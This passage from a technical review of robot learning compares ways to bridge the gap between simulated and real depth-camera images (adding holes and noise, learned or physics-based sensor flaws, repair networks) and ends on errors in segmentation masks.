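The first part of this decline probably occurs because the policy had never encountered a hole. In training, the mask marked every pixel as valid, so the network never learned how to respond to a pixel marked as missing. Lost information is an unlikely cause, because a hole rate of 0.5% removes little more than one of the 256 blocks in an average image, and that block will seldom cover the cube. Failing on unfamiliar holes is distribution shift rather than a shortcut, since the distances were a genuine cue to the cube's position and remained just as accurate at the surviving pixels.

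Noise added only at deployment barely changed the success of policies trained on perfect depth. At 20 times the measured level, it changed their success by −1.1, +0.6 and −0.8 points. Simulated depth is more precise and more complete than real depth, but these policies relied only on its completeness.

Removing holes at deployment did not help a policy that had trained with them. In 26 such tests, the success rate never changed by more than 4.1 points, and no change was significant after correction. Rasool and colleagues conclude that a policy learns how much to rely on depth during training and mostly keeps that level of reliance afterward.

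### Two measures of reliance

To find out whether a policy used its depth input, Rasool and colleagues ran each trained policy again with a blank depth image, in which every pixel had the median distance of the original frame and the mask marked every pixel as valid. They define reliance as

R = average over seeds of (success with normal depth − success with blank depth)

For policies trained on depth images without holes, reliance on depth in PickCube was 40.4 points with ResNet-18, 34.9 with DINOv2 and 51.8 with MoGe-2. These figures are implausibly large next to depth's benefit of about 10 points. Blanking the depth image lowered success to 25 to 42 points below that of the color-only policy, but if it only removed information, success would be expected to fall roughly to the color-only level. A perfectly flat depth image is unlike anything in the training data, and this unfamiliarity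 probably disrupts the policy too. The team estimates that it may account for about three-quarters of the measured reliance.

Their other test replaces the depth image with one from a random moment in a different scene, so it looks like ordinary depth but shows the wrong arrangement of objects. For policies trained on depth without holes, the swap lowered performance by 8.1 points with ResNet-18, 29.8 with DINOv2 and 33.2 with MoGe-2. The ResNet-18 policy made little use of the geometry, even though it had appeared to rely heavily on depth when the team blanked the depth image.

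The loss from a swap can also exceed the benefit of depth, because a policy that relies on the substitute may reach for a cube that isn't there. The swap therefore measures how much depth influences the policy's actions, not how much it improves them. One remaining weakness is that the color and depth images don't match after the swap, and such mismatches were also absent from training.

The swap barely changed the success of policies trained with holes at the camera's rate, by 1.9, −0.4 and 2.4 points on PickCube and 1.4 on StackCube, so they had effectively learned to work from color. Reliance on depth, as measured by the swap, halved at much lower hole rates of 0.9% for ResNet-18, 1.9% for DINOv2 and 6.1% for MoGe-2. These estimates are rough because there were only eight seeds. For ResNet-18, the plausible range is 0.4% to 7.6%.

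This response is much stronger than expected from the earlier two-cue example, in which training weighted each cue by its accuracy. Five-sixths of the wrist camera's distances were still as accurate as before, and an ideal policy would have kept using them.

### Why a correct validity mask made things worse

A hole puts a zero in the depth image and a mark in the validity mask. To find out which of the two makes a policy ignore depth, Rasool and colleagues varied them independently. They either left the zero in place or replaced it with the depth value of the nearest valid pixel, and they paired each version with either a correct mask or one that marked every pixel as valid. They trained and tested policies under each of the four conditions.

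The table gives reliance in the PickCube task, measured by blanking. The values for filled holes marked as valid are derived from the team's published average effects.

| Depth at the holes | Validity mask | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Marks the holes | 4.7 | 2.7 | 17.9 |
| Filled | Marks the holes | 5.3 | 4.4 | 23.2 |
| Zero | Marks everything valid | 16.0 | 22.9 | 56.6 |
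| Filled | Marks everything valid | 39.8 | 33.6 | 52.7 |
| No holes to begin with | Marks everything valid | 40.4 | 34.9 | 51.8 |

Filling the holes made little difference as long as the mask still marked them. Marking every pixel as valid made the policies use depth again, even with the zeros still in place. None of the three did significantly better than with color alone, because the zeros made about a sixth of the wrist image look like a surface touching the lens. ResNet-18 did 5.1 points worse, a difference just short of significance.

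The policies regained most of the benefit only when the holes were filled and the mask marked every pixel as valid. The benefit was then 7.1 points for ResNet-18, 7.4 for DINOv2 and 10.6 for MoGe-2. The policies did better when the mask did not distinguish filled values from measurements, even though the filled values were only guesses.

Rasool and colleagues propose that a mask that marks missing regions in every frame trains the network to treat the whole depth input as unreliable. They did not examine the network's internal features, so this is still a hypothesis. In practice, supplying an accurate mask may train the policy to ignore a useful sensor. Their remedy, filling missing regions from neighboring pixels, is also risky on a real robot because it can assign false distances to the object the arm is about to grasp.

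### Holes on real robots

All of these policies ran in simulation, but measurements from real cameras confirm that holes are common enough to matter. The D435i camera that *PEBRE* (2026) describes as an add-on for the Pepper robot returned no valid distance at 9.5% of pixels. *PRISM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that usually under 10% of pixels were missing in its data. Both figures allow for far more missing pixels than the 0.5% that was enough to hurt policies trained on complete depth.

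Real holes, however, tend to appear in particular places. Stereo cameras often produce them along object boundaries, according to Liu and colleagues, while laser-based cameras also have trouble with black surfaces. In their experiments, the microwave's glass door appeared as a hole, and the fork was invisible in the raw depth image. *Morphometric Imitation* (2026), which tested a robot hand with a laser-based camera, likewise found distances missing on parts of a small flashlight, a black alarm clock and the head of a hammer, all objects the hand was supposed to grasp.

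Rasool and colleagues tested whether hole placement mattered by arranging the simulated holes in the spatial pattern of their real camera. Success changed by −2.2, +0.5 and −1.0 points, and none of these changes was significant. This is weak evidence that placement doesn't matter, because the policies were already ignoring depth at the camera's hole rate, so rearranging the holes could do little further harm. The test also did not cover holes concentrated on the object to be grasped. In the grasping tests of *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), a robot using raw depth picked up a transparent cup in 12 of 20 attempts but could not grasp a transparent storage box.

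Liang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that it matters where depth errors appear in the training images. They trained three kinds of policy on simulated color and depth images for six tasks, including stacking shiny cubes and putting bread into a microwave, then tested them on real arms with D435 cameras. Policies trained on clean depth succeeded in 38.9% of trials. Adding random noise, random missing pixels and eroded edges during training raised this to 53.4%. Using a learned model to place holes and errors according to the materials in the scene instead raised it to 92.1%.

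The random version deleted between 5% and 15% of the pixels, so its policies had encountered holes, but those holes were not tied to particular surfaces. The learned model also changed the errors in the measured distances, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to holes alone. In a separate comparison, removing the component that predicts holes lowered success from 92.5% to 81.5%.

Walking robots provide less precise evidence about holes. *VisualMimic* (2025) trained a humanoid robot to move objects using depth images of 80 by 45 pixels. During training, it covered patches of up to 30 by 30 pixels, a quarter of the image, and without this masking the real robot behaved unstably. Other work changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of holes. *Now You See That* (2026) applies eight operations to simulated depth, including stereo holes, spatially correlated noise and isolated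 dead pixels. *DAWN* (2026) cites another group's increase of 56 percentage points from eight depth augmentations combined.

### Wrong distances that noise does not imitate

The finding that noise is harmless depends on the kind of noise. Rasool and colleagues gave each pixel an independent error, which largely cancels when a network combines neighboring pixels. Averaging over a block of 8 by 8 pixels reduces an independent error of 4.5 mm to about 0.6 mm, but it doesn't reduce the error if the whole block is 4.5 mm too close.

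Real cameras make shared errors like these. *Comparing Commercial Depth Sensor Accuracy for Medical Applications* (2026) found that the D405 had a mean error of 3.28 mm at 33 cm and 5.45 mm at 50 cm on pork belly. Rasool and colleagues' formula gives noise of only about 0.9 and 1.8 mm at those distances. The two studies used different materials, but they also measured different quantities. Fitting a plane to the measured points captures their scatter and misses any error that shifts the whole surface, because the plane shifts with it. The errors on pork belly are still mostly within the range that the simulated policies tolerated, but that tolerance applied to independent errors.

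The pattern also varies between cameras. In *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025), the OAK-D Pro's points fell in separate layers, while the other three cameras' points were scattered. *Geometry-Aware Sparse Depth Sampling for High-Fidelity RGB-D Depth Completion in Robotic Systems* (2025) surveys earlier measurements and concludes that depth errors depend on a surface's material and angle, contrary to the assumption that noise is independent and identically distributed.

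At the edges of objects, a depth image can contain flying points, which lie in empty space between the object and the background. Their number depends on how depth is estimated. *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (2026) compared methods at pixels near large jumps in distance. A conventional stereo matcher, which discards ambiguous matches, produced 1.1% flying points but returned a distance at only 45% of these pixels. With MoGe-2, a neural depth estimator, 46% of the edge points were flying points. A stereo camera that works like the conventional matcher would mainly add holes around the cube, and replacing its output with a neural estimate could fill those holes with false surfaces.

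Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption*, tested a mixture of such flaws on 18 simulated tasks. At their stronger setting, they deleted half of the pixels at depth edges and read each pixel's distance from a point about half a pixel away, so some pixels near an edge got the distance of the wrong surface. They also added stereo noise that grew with distance, but only 0.5% random holes. The success rate of 3D Diffuser Actor, a policy trained on clean depth, fell from 81.3% to 15.0%. At a milder setting, with 30% of edge pixels deleted, its success rate was 55.0%.

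This result shows that a policy can fail even when the rate of random holes is low. It does not outright contradict the finding about noise, because missing edge pixels are also holes and the experiment did not test the flaws separately. The policy's design may also have contributed. 3D Diffuser Actor uses depth to assign each image feature a position in space, so a wrong distance puts the feature in the wrong place. Rasool and colleagues' policies received depth as an additional image and could rely on color instead.

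Training 3D Diffuser Actor on a mixture of clean and corrupted depth raised its success at the stronger setting to 47.8%, but it then succeeded only 64.8% of the time on clean depth. Training on real data did not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues trained the same policy on real demonstrations with raw depth for five tasks involving transparent, shiny or thin objects, and it succeeded in 34 of 150 trials. Liu and colleagues trained depth-only policies on 50 real demonstrations per task with raw D435 images. The robot never put the toothpaste into a cup, and it stacked bowls in 3 of 15 attempts. When a neural network cleaned the depth in both training and use, the robot succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts with the toothpaste and 9 of 15 with the bowls. The raw-depth policies were trained on images with the camera's flaws, so unfamiliarity with those flaws cannot explain the difference.

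A second camera may not reveal that the first has missed a transparent object. Yang and colleagues point out that several cameras can all measure the distance to the background behind the object and produce matching readings. The policy then receives depth data for a scene in which the object is missing.

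## Is it better to degrade the simulated depth or to clean the real depth?

*DiffuDepGrasp* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on a real Franka arm that had to pick up objects from a table. The policy received the arm's joint positions and the three latest depth images from a fixed RealSense D455, but no color, and chose an action ten times a second. It learned from about 1,200 grasps of six kinds of object, which a teacher with privileged state had completed in simulation. The team tested the policy on those six kinds and six new ones, with 20 attempts planned for each, and counted a grasp as successful if the arm lifted the object 40 cm without dropping it.

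| Depth in training | Depth on the robot | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Raw | 91.3% | 0% |
| Perfect, plus random noise | Raw | 85.6% | 0% |
| Perfect | Raw, with holes filled | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| Estimated from color | Estimated from color | 83.8% | 78.7% |
| Drawn by a model of the sensor | Raw | Not tested | 58.0% |
| Perfect, with the model's flaws grafted on | Raw | Not tested | 95.7% |

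The simulated rates cover only the six training objects and a wider range of starting positions, so they are not directly comparable with the real ones. A few of the single-object rates, such as 35.7% for the cube, are impossible with 20 attempts, so the number of attempts probably varied. The differences between the methods are too large for this to matter.

### What filling the holes shows

The policy trained on perfect depth never succeeded with the camera's raw depth images, but with the same weights it succeeded in 46.5% of attempts once a standard image-processing routine had filled the holes in them. The arm, the gripper and the friction between fingers and fruit were the same in both tests, so the whole increase came from filling the holes. As in Rasool and colleagues' simulations, the holes were unfamiliar to the policy, which is distribution shift rather than a shortcut.

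The test does not show why the other half of the attempts failed. The routine fills a hole from the pixels around it, so a hole at the edge of an apple may be filled with the depth of the tabletop, or with depths that slope from the apple to the tabletop. The routine also left errors in the measured distances uncorrected. A mismatch between simulated and real physics is unlikely to be the main cause, because the policy trained with grafted flaws learned from the same teacher and succeeded in 95.7% of attempts on the same arm.

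Adding random noise to the simulated depth images during training did not help. Zhou and colleagues describe the noise as uniform, whereas the holes in the camera's images follow the outlines of objects and of the gripper. They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure how closely each policy's training images resembled the images it received on the robot. FID compares the statistics of features that a network pretrained on photographs extracts from two sets of images, with lower values meaning greater similarity. The distance between perfect simulated depth and raw camera depth was 422. Adding random noise to the simulated images reduced it to 242.2, and filling the holes in the real ones reduced it to 241.7. Although these scores are nearly the same, the policy trained with noise never succeeded, while the one that received filled images succeeded in 46.5% of attempts, so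 FID is a poor substitute for a test on the robot.

Estimating depth from color avoids the depth sensor. Zhou and colleagues used Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates depth from a single color image, on both the simulated and the real images, so the policy encountered the network's mistakes during training. The policy scored 7.5 percentage points lower in simulation than with perfect depth, but on the six training objects it lost only another 4.8 points on the robot. The team objects that such estimates lack a reliable absolute scale and can change from one frame to the next.

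These weaknesses do not always matter much. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by the language model GPT-6, compared exact simulator depth with depth that another network predicted from the color images. Even after rescaling to fit the robot's geometry, the predictions were wrong by a few centimeters. They still improved manipulation almost as much as simulator depth did, and both kinds of depth sharply reduced the number of grasps that closed on nothing. However, GPT-6 also received a written warning, which a small imitation policy does not have, that the predictions were estimates and were least reliable around thin objects and at edges where one object hides another.

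### Grafting learned flaws onto exact geometry

To put realistic flaws into simulated images, Zhou and colleagues first recorded 80 trajectories of the real robot handling six objects. They used the D455's color and depth images and did not need to measure the positions of the objects or match them to computer models.

They then trained a diffusion model, a network that starts from an image of pure random values and removes the randomness in steps until a plausible image remains. In each training step, they took a real depth image, holes included, and mixed in a known amount of random noise ε. The network received the mixture d_k, the noise level k and a guide image c, and had to predict the noise:

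loss = ‖ ε − ε_θ(d_k, c, k) ‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction. The guide is a smooth depth map that another network, Video Depth Anything, estimated from the color video. It shows the shape of the scene without the sensor's flaws, so the diffusion model learns which flaws the D455 produces for a given shape. When the guide comes from a simulated scene, the model generates a depth image of that scene with similar flaws.

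These images show the holes in plausible places, but their distances are only approximately right. The team therefore used them only for the flaws. A threshold picks out the flawed regions of the predicted image, such as holes, and records them in a mask M, which is 1 inside those regions and 0 elsewhere. The final training image is

d_final = d_sim × (1 − M) + d_pred × M

where d_sim is the simulator's perfect depth and d_pred is the diffusion model's image. Suppose a pixel on an apple is exactly 62.0 cm from the camera and the model draws it at 64.5 cm. The mask is 0 there, so the final image keeps 62.0 cm. If the model draws a hole at the apple's edge, the mask is 1 and the hole replaces the exact distance.

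Without this grafting step, success fell from 95.7% to 58.0%. Realism does not explain the difference. The team passed 8,000 depth images through a pretrained network and plotted the features in two dimensions. Both the grafted and ungrafted images overlapped heavily with the real ones.

The likely explanation is that the teacher's actions fit the apple's true position. If the image shows the apple 2.5 cm too far away, the student learns to stop 2.5 cm short of the surface it sees. On the robot, where most measured distances are nearly right, the student then closes the gripper too early. If the error varies from image to image, the student can learn only the average offset. Such a shift would barely show in a plot of general image features, because the picture still looks like an apple with ragged edges.

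Outside the mask, the grafted images contain perfect, noise-free depth. The policy's success fits Rasool and colleagues' finding that holes do far more damage than noise. But when trained with holes, their policies learned to ignore depth, while Zhou and colleagues' policy still used it. One probable reason is that Rasool and colleagues' policies could use color instead, whereas Zhou and colleagues' policy had no other view of the object. The two experiments also placed the holes differently.

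Zhou and colleagues state that their model mainly reproduces missing regions and does not yet cover the wrong distances at the boundaries of transparent objects. The test objects hardly probed these limits, as they were mostly fruit and simple things such as a cube, a can and a loaf of bread.

### Adding errors to the measured distances

Other teams also add errors to the distances that remain. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealD²iff*, trained two diffusion models in sequence. The coarse model learns errors that extend over large areas, such as a surface that is too far away or slightly bent. To keep it from learning fine grain, the team filtered the rapid pixel-to-pixel variation out of its training examples. The coarse model also estimates, for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, how far its result still is from a real depth image. The fine model then adds jitter, displaced edges and reflections,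 and its training loss gives three times as much weight to blocks with a large remaining difference. The result is

D_fine = D_sim + Δ_c + Δ_f

where Δ_c and Δ_f are the coarse and fine errors. Unlike grafting, this changes distances all over the image. Because the models generate only the error and add it to the exact depth, the true geometry remains the starting point.

The team tested four policy designs on a real Franka arm with a D435. The tasks were picking up a cube, placing a banana, putting a can on a plate and stacking cubes, with 900 simulated demonstrations and 30 real attempts per task. Overall, policies trained on perfect depth succeeded in 144 of 480 attempts, or 30%. Policies trained with the learned errors succeeded in 407, or 85%, compared with 416 for perfect depth in simulation.

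In a separate comparison on the stacking task, simple random noise raised success from 25% to 52%, and the learned errors raised it to 92%. The 92% figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, where stacking succeeded in 67% to 80% of attempts.

Random noise helped in Liang and colleagues' experiment but not in Zhou and colleagues'. Liang and colleagues' policies also received color images, which they could use when the depth was poor. This cannot fully explain the difference, because a depth-only policy in another experiment, described below, reached 61% with random noise and random holes. The cameras, objects and noise settings all differed too.

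The same group's later system, PRISM, separates holes from errors explicitly:

D_syn = (1 − M) × (D_sim + R)

M is 1 at a hole, and R is the error in the measured distance. A frozen network pretrained to recover 3D geometry provides clues to the material, which are useful because metal tends to produce holes while glass and plastic tend to produce wrong distances. Holes cover so few pixels that a network could get a low loss by predicting none. Liang and colleagues therefore gave hole pixels three times the weight of others in the loss. They also kept every hole pixel in each training step but used only the hardest 10% to 25% of the valid pixels.

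### Simulating the stereo camera itself

Engineers can also compute the flaws from physics instead of learning them from examples. In *Close the Optical Sensing Domain Gap by Physics-Grounded Active Stereo Sensor Simulation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated a RealSense D415, which projects infrared dots and compares two infrared images. Their simulator projects the camera's actual dot pattern into the scene and traces the light to both imagers. It then adds noise fitted to 33 sets of 100 infrared images and runs a stereo matching algorithm on the resulting pair. On a glass bottle, the simulated dots pass through or scatter, so the matching fails and leaves a hole in the depth image.

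*Domain Randomization-Enhanced Depth Simulation and Restoration for Perceiving and Grasping* (2022) describes a similar simulator, built on the graphics program Blender. The simulator varies the scenes so that the simulated infrared images cover a wider range than real ones.

The accuracy of the physics simulation depends on how accurately the materials are described. For each object, Zhang and colleagues had the robot arm move a camera around it for about two minutes. They then ran a search, lasting up to an hour, for the reflection properties that best reproduced the images in both visible and infrared light. The stereo matching runs on a graphics processor at more than 200 images per second, so the simulator is fast enough for training.

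In the grasping test, the arm used depth without color from a wrist camera and tried to grasp eight objects ten times each. Six were optically difficult or otherwise challenging everyday objects, including bottles and a golden ball. The policy trained on physics-based simulated stereo succeeded in 77 of 80 attempts, compared with 55 for a policy trained on a simpler stereo simulation that did not trace light through materials, and 49 for one trained on perfect depth. All three policies also had random noise and random holes in their training images, so the 28 additional successes over perfect depth are a gain beyond what random flaws provide. The gain was largest for the golden ball, from 3 successes to 10. With a tennis ball, whose fuzzy surface is easy to measure, the policy trained on perfect depth succeeded in all 10 attempts.

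Liang and colleagues' real-robot comparison of clean depth with random and learned flaws also included two stereo simulations and an earlier learned model.

| Depth in training | Success on the robot |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 38.9% |
| Random noise and holes | 53.4% |
| Simple stereo simulation | 64.9% |
| Physics-based stereo simulation | 78.2% |
| Stable-Sim2Real, an earlier learned model | 89.1% |
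| PRISM | 92.1% |

The team also gives results by task for one of the three kinds of policy. That policy put a can on a plate in every attempt with either the physics-based simulation or PRISM. It put bread into a microwave in about 10 of 20 attempts with the physics-based simulation and 17 of 20 with PRISM. Learned flaws seem to help most with glass doors and cluttered scenes. But the comparison comes from PRISM's developers, and a physics-based simulation depends heavily on how carefully someone has matched the materials.

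### Repairing the real image

Liu and colleagues instead cleaned the real depth. They trained their policies on simulated depth without added noise and placed a network called a camera depth model between the real camera and the policy. The network takes the color image and the raw depth image, including its holes, and returns a complete depth image with absolute distances. It processes color and depth in separate encoders and combines their features at each position. The color image shows where one object ends and the next begins, and the surviving depth measurements provide the scale.

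Training such a network requires pairs of flawed and correct depth images of the same scene. Real cameras supply only the flawed images and simulators only the correct ones, so the team first had to find a way to degrade simulated depth. They mounted seven depth cameras on one frame and recorded more than 17,000 images with each, in kitchens, offices, markets and other places. For each camera, they trained one network to predict from the color image where holes would appear, and another to predict the camera's distorted distances. They then applied these networks to more than 280,000 simulated images with known depth to produce the training pairs. Some of the simulated images came from the dataset that accompanies the Blender-based stereo simulator.

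The network for distorted distances had the same weakness as Zhou and colleagues' ungrafted images: it lost the correct scale. Liu and colleagues corrected this with a guided filter. Within each small window of the image, the filter stretches and shifts the distorted distances to fit the exact ones as closely as possible:

b = x × g + y

where g is the distorted distance, b is the corrected one, and x and y are constant within the window. The result keeps the shape of the distortion but has roughly the right scale. Grafting, adding errors to exact depth and this filter are three ways of tying a learned image back to the simulator's geometry.

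On the robot, a UR5 arm, the policies failed completely without depth repair and often succeeded with it. The team tested the microwave and table-clearing tasks with a D435 and with an L515, which measures distance with a laser. They also swapped the two repair models.

| Camera | Repair | Microwave task | Clearing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| D435 | None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| D435 | Model for the D435 | 26 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
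| D435 | Model for the L515 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| L515 | None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| L515 | Model for the L515 | 18 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| L515 | Model for the D435 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

In simulation, the same policies had completed between 40% and 64% of attempts. Some of the real-world rates are higher, probably because the objects' positions varied less on the real table. When either of two general-purpose networks was used to improve the depth images, the policies completed at most 7 of 30 attempts at each task, so cleaning that isn't fitted to the camera may not help much.

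A more accurate depth image did not guarantee better control. On a public set of D435 images, the model for the L515 had a mean error of 1.8 cm, compared with 2.6 cm for the D435's own model. With the D435 on the robot, however, the D435's own model was clearly better in both tasks. The robot picked up the fork in all 30 attempts with either model, but it picked up the plate in 15 attempts with the D435 model and in none with the L515 model. The plate is thin, so it has little effect on an error averaged over all pixels.

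Repairing real depth images takes time. On an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, the whole process added 0.151 seconds per image, which allows slightly more than six images per second. Another repair network, D3RoMa, took 1.5 seconds.

Earlier attempts to repair real depth images had reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested three algorithms that estimate an object's position and orientation from depth alone, all trained on perfect depth. On raw D415 images, the best of them was within 10° and 10 mm in 13.7% of cases. That fell to 1.7% after the ClearGrasp network had completed the images, and to zero after the TransCG network had done so. The same algorithm reached 63.4% on raw images when trained on simulated stereo. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the repair networks performed poorly on unfamiliar objects and added false structure. Neither network had been fitted to this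 camera the way Liu and colleagues fitted theirs.

### Clean depth as a training target for a walking robot

A four-legged robot climbing stairs has little time for a separate repair step. *DAWN* makes the repair part of what the policy's own network learns. The method builds on a world model, a network that keeps a running summary of what the robot has sensed and done and uses it to predict what comes next. An ordinary world model receives a depth image and learns to reconstruct that same image from its summary. In *DAWN*, the network receives a flawed image but must reconstruct the perfect one. In simplified notation, the loss is

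−ln p( x_clean | z, h ) + β × KL( q(z | h, x_noisy) ‖ p(z | h) )

where h is the summary of the past, z is what the network extracts from the current flawed image x_noisy, and x_clean is the perfect version. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes z for containing anything that the past did not already predict, with β setting the strength of the penalty. Details of the sensor noise are costly under the second term and useless for the first, so training tends to remove them from z.

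An additional loss trains the network to compute similar internal states from the clean and flawed images of the same scene, and dissimilar states from images of different scenes. The clean images are needed only during training. The policy acts on h, so *DAWN* needs no more computation on the robot than an ordinary world model.

The simulated flaws imitate those of a D435i: random errors of 1 cm, a few false points in the distance, and pixels that drop out at depth edges with a probability of up to 60%. In simulation, *DAWN*'s robot crossed stairs, gaps and steps in 96.9% of attempts. The rate was 91.4% with a world model trained on clean images, and 94.5% with one that trained on flawed images but also had to reconstruct the flaws. With perfect depth throughout, it was 98.5%. At the highest difficulty, doubling the noise from its training level lowered the success rate by 6.5 points for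 *DAWN* and 17.5 points for the model trained on clean images.

The hardware results are less decisive. A Unitree Go1 with the camera's built-in filters switched off made ten attempts at each difficulty level. Indoors, all three methods succeeded almost every time and fell to 90% only on the highest stairs and the widest gap. Outdoors, where sunlight interferes with the infrared pattern, they differed on the hardest obstacles:

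| Outdoor obstacle | *DAWN* | Trained on flawed images only | Trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, 18 cm | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Gap, 70 cm | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Step, 45 cm | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The order matches the simulation, but the differences between 21, 16 and 14 successes out of 30 could be due to chance. Indoors, a policy trained on perfect depth worked almost perfectly with raw camera images, although comparable policies for robot arms failed completely. A walking robot can also feel the ground through its legs, and a stair edge is much larger than a fork. In simulation, a robot without a camera climbed the stairs in 74.6% of attempts but crossed only 26.2% of the gaps.

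### Comparing accuracy, delay and data

Success rates from different studies don't show which approach is better, because the tasks range from picking up a pear to closing a microwave. The direct comparisons favor degrading the simulated images, but they tested good degradation methods against weak repair methods. Zhou and colleagues used a standard hole-filling routine for repair, and Zhang and colleagues used two older networks. None of the studies tested both a camera depth model and learned sensor flaws on the same tasks.

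| Approach | Real data or measurements | Added delay on the robot | Dependence on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafted flaws | 80 recorded trajectories | None | Learned from a D455 |
| Learned holes and errors (PRISM) | 45,000 training images | None | Degrades with other measuring principles |
| Physics-based stereo simulation | Sensor noise and dot pattern, plus up to an hour per object | None | Modeled on a D415 |
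| Camera depth model | Over 17,000 images per camera | 0.151 s | Success falls with another camera's model |
| Depth estimated from color | None for the depth sensor | One network run per image | Doesn't use the depth sensor |
| Clean reconstruction target (*DAWN*) | A noise model | None | Noise model imitates a D435i |

Delay matters most for fast robots. A robot walking at 1 m/s moves 15 cm during the 0.151 seconds a repair takes, and the small computer on a Go1 would take longer than a desktop graphics card. Zhou and colleagues' arm chose a new action every 0.1 seconds, so this repair would have been too slow for it. Liu and colleagues' arm did its slower tasks even with this delay.

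A policy that learned one camera's flaws may need retraining if an engineer changes the camera. With repair, only the repair model has to change, which also makes repair the natural choice for a policy that nobody can retrain. The overlap between PRISM's predicted holes and the real ones fell only from 95% to 92% on a Kinect camera that was absent from its training data, but its developers expect worse results with sensors that measure distance in a different way. PRISM also generates each frame separately, so its flaws may flicker more than a real camera's.

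The two approaches also depend on each other for data. Liu and colleagues had to learn the cameras' flaws to train their repair models. Liang and colleagues used the repair models that accompany Liu and colleagues' dataset to obtain clean versions of real scenes for *RealD²iff*, which could then learn any mistakes in the repaired images as if they were camera flaws.

Liu and colleagues call adding noise in simulation a last resort because it can destroy the fine geometry that precise manipulation needs. Rasool and colleagues' results with holes in training support that concern, but the policies trained with grafted or learned flaws did well on real robots, so the damage is avoidable. *RealD²iff* objects to cleaning the real depth because a policy trained in ideal conditions becomes fragile when the repair is imperfect. The results with exchanged repair models support this, since a moderately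 wrong repair reduced successes on the clearing task from 14 to none.

Degrading the simulated depth images cannot supply information that the real sensor never captured. In Liu and colleagues' clearing task, a depth-only policy trained on perfectly realistic flaws would have learned, correctly, that the depth image contains no fork. The repair model could add the fork because it had the color image. A policy that receives color along with degraded depth has the same information and could learn to use it directly, as the policies in *RealD²iff* and PRISM may have done.

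### When a repair invents a surface

A hole in a depth image shows where data is missing, but once the hole is filled, the guessed values look the same as measured ones. The policy then reaches for a guessed surface as confidently as for a measured one. Giving the policy a mask of the guessed pixels may not solve this, because in Rasool and colleagues' tests an accurate mask led policies to ignore depth.

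Guessed depth can be good enough for grasping, as it was for the fork. In the raw data, the fork merged with the plate. Its shape was still inaccurate after the repair, according to Liu and colleagues, but the robot picked it up every time with the D435. A gripper that closes on a thin object from both sides tolerates some error in the object's outline.

Large areas of wrong depth are more dangerous because, as Liu and colleagues warn, they can mislead the repair model. In their example, the L515 recorded a metal surface as a hole. The color image contained few clues, and the model followed the faulty depth reading. Reflective metal and clear glass are therefore a problem for repair as well as for the sensor, particularly where the surface has no visible texture or edges.

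For a walking robot, the equivalent mistake is to detect solid ground where there is a gap. *DAWN*'s reconstruction of clean terrain from a flawed image is also a guess. Most of its simulated flaws are of the less dangerous kind. When a pixel drops out at an edge, the noise model replaces it with the largest distance among its neighbors, which makes a gap look wider at its near edge. The network therefore gets little training on errors that make a gap look narrower or cover it completely, which would lead the robot to step into it.

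An engineer can reduce the risk by adding the camera's flaws to the simulated images, running the repair model on them, and training the policy on the result, so that the training data includes the repair model's errors. Liu and colleagues' policies trained only on perfect depth, so they first encountered those errors on the robot. Zhou and colleagues' depth-from-color policy did train on its network's output, and it lost less than five points between simulation and the robot on familiar objects. Because the teacher's actions would still fit the true surface, the student could learn to correct recurring errors, but not a false surface that the repair model produces only in the real kitchen.

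## What happens when object labels are better in simulation than on the robot?

A simulator can output an exact segmentation mask, which labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. No sensor on the robot measures this, so a segmentation model, usually a network trained on labeled photographs, has to estimate the mask from the camera image.

Policies use masks in different ways. Wang and colleagues used their masks to black out everything except the retractor. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole image and adds the mask as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (Qi and Yang, 2026) also keeps the whole image. It uses a pretrained network to turn the image into a grid of features, then adds a learned vector, called a prompt, to the features inside the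 mask. A mobile robot can also combine the masks from many frames into a map of the objects around it.

### What goes wrong in a predicted mask

The most common flaw in labels on the robot is a ragged or displaced border. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) recognized gates with a small segmentation model that rounded off their corners, missed their true edges and sometimes labeled background as a gate. A model can also miss an object, merge two that touch, or pick the wrong one. In *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026), SAM 3, a model that finds objects from a short written description, sometimes produced an incorrect mask, which a person corrected with a click before training.

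Other errors appear only over time. A mask can lose part of an object in one frame and regain it in the next, or it can arrive late. In *TrajWAM*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average delay of 69 milliseconds for SAM 3. In that time, an object on their fastest conveyor belt, which runs at 10 cm/s, moves about 7 mm.

Suppose the gripper approaches a 4 cm cube, and the policy judges the distance by the area of the cube's mask. Apparent width shrinks in proportion to distance, so apparent area A shrinks with its square. If the mask has area A₀ at the known distance z₀, the policy's estimate is

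z = z₀ × √(A₀ / A)

If a predicted mask is missing a tenth of its pixels at 20 cm, the estimated distance is 20 / √0.9, or about 21.1 cm. This is 5% too high, so the gripper would travel about a centimeter too far. By comparison, the wrist camera's depth noise at this distance is about a third of a millimeter.

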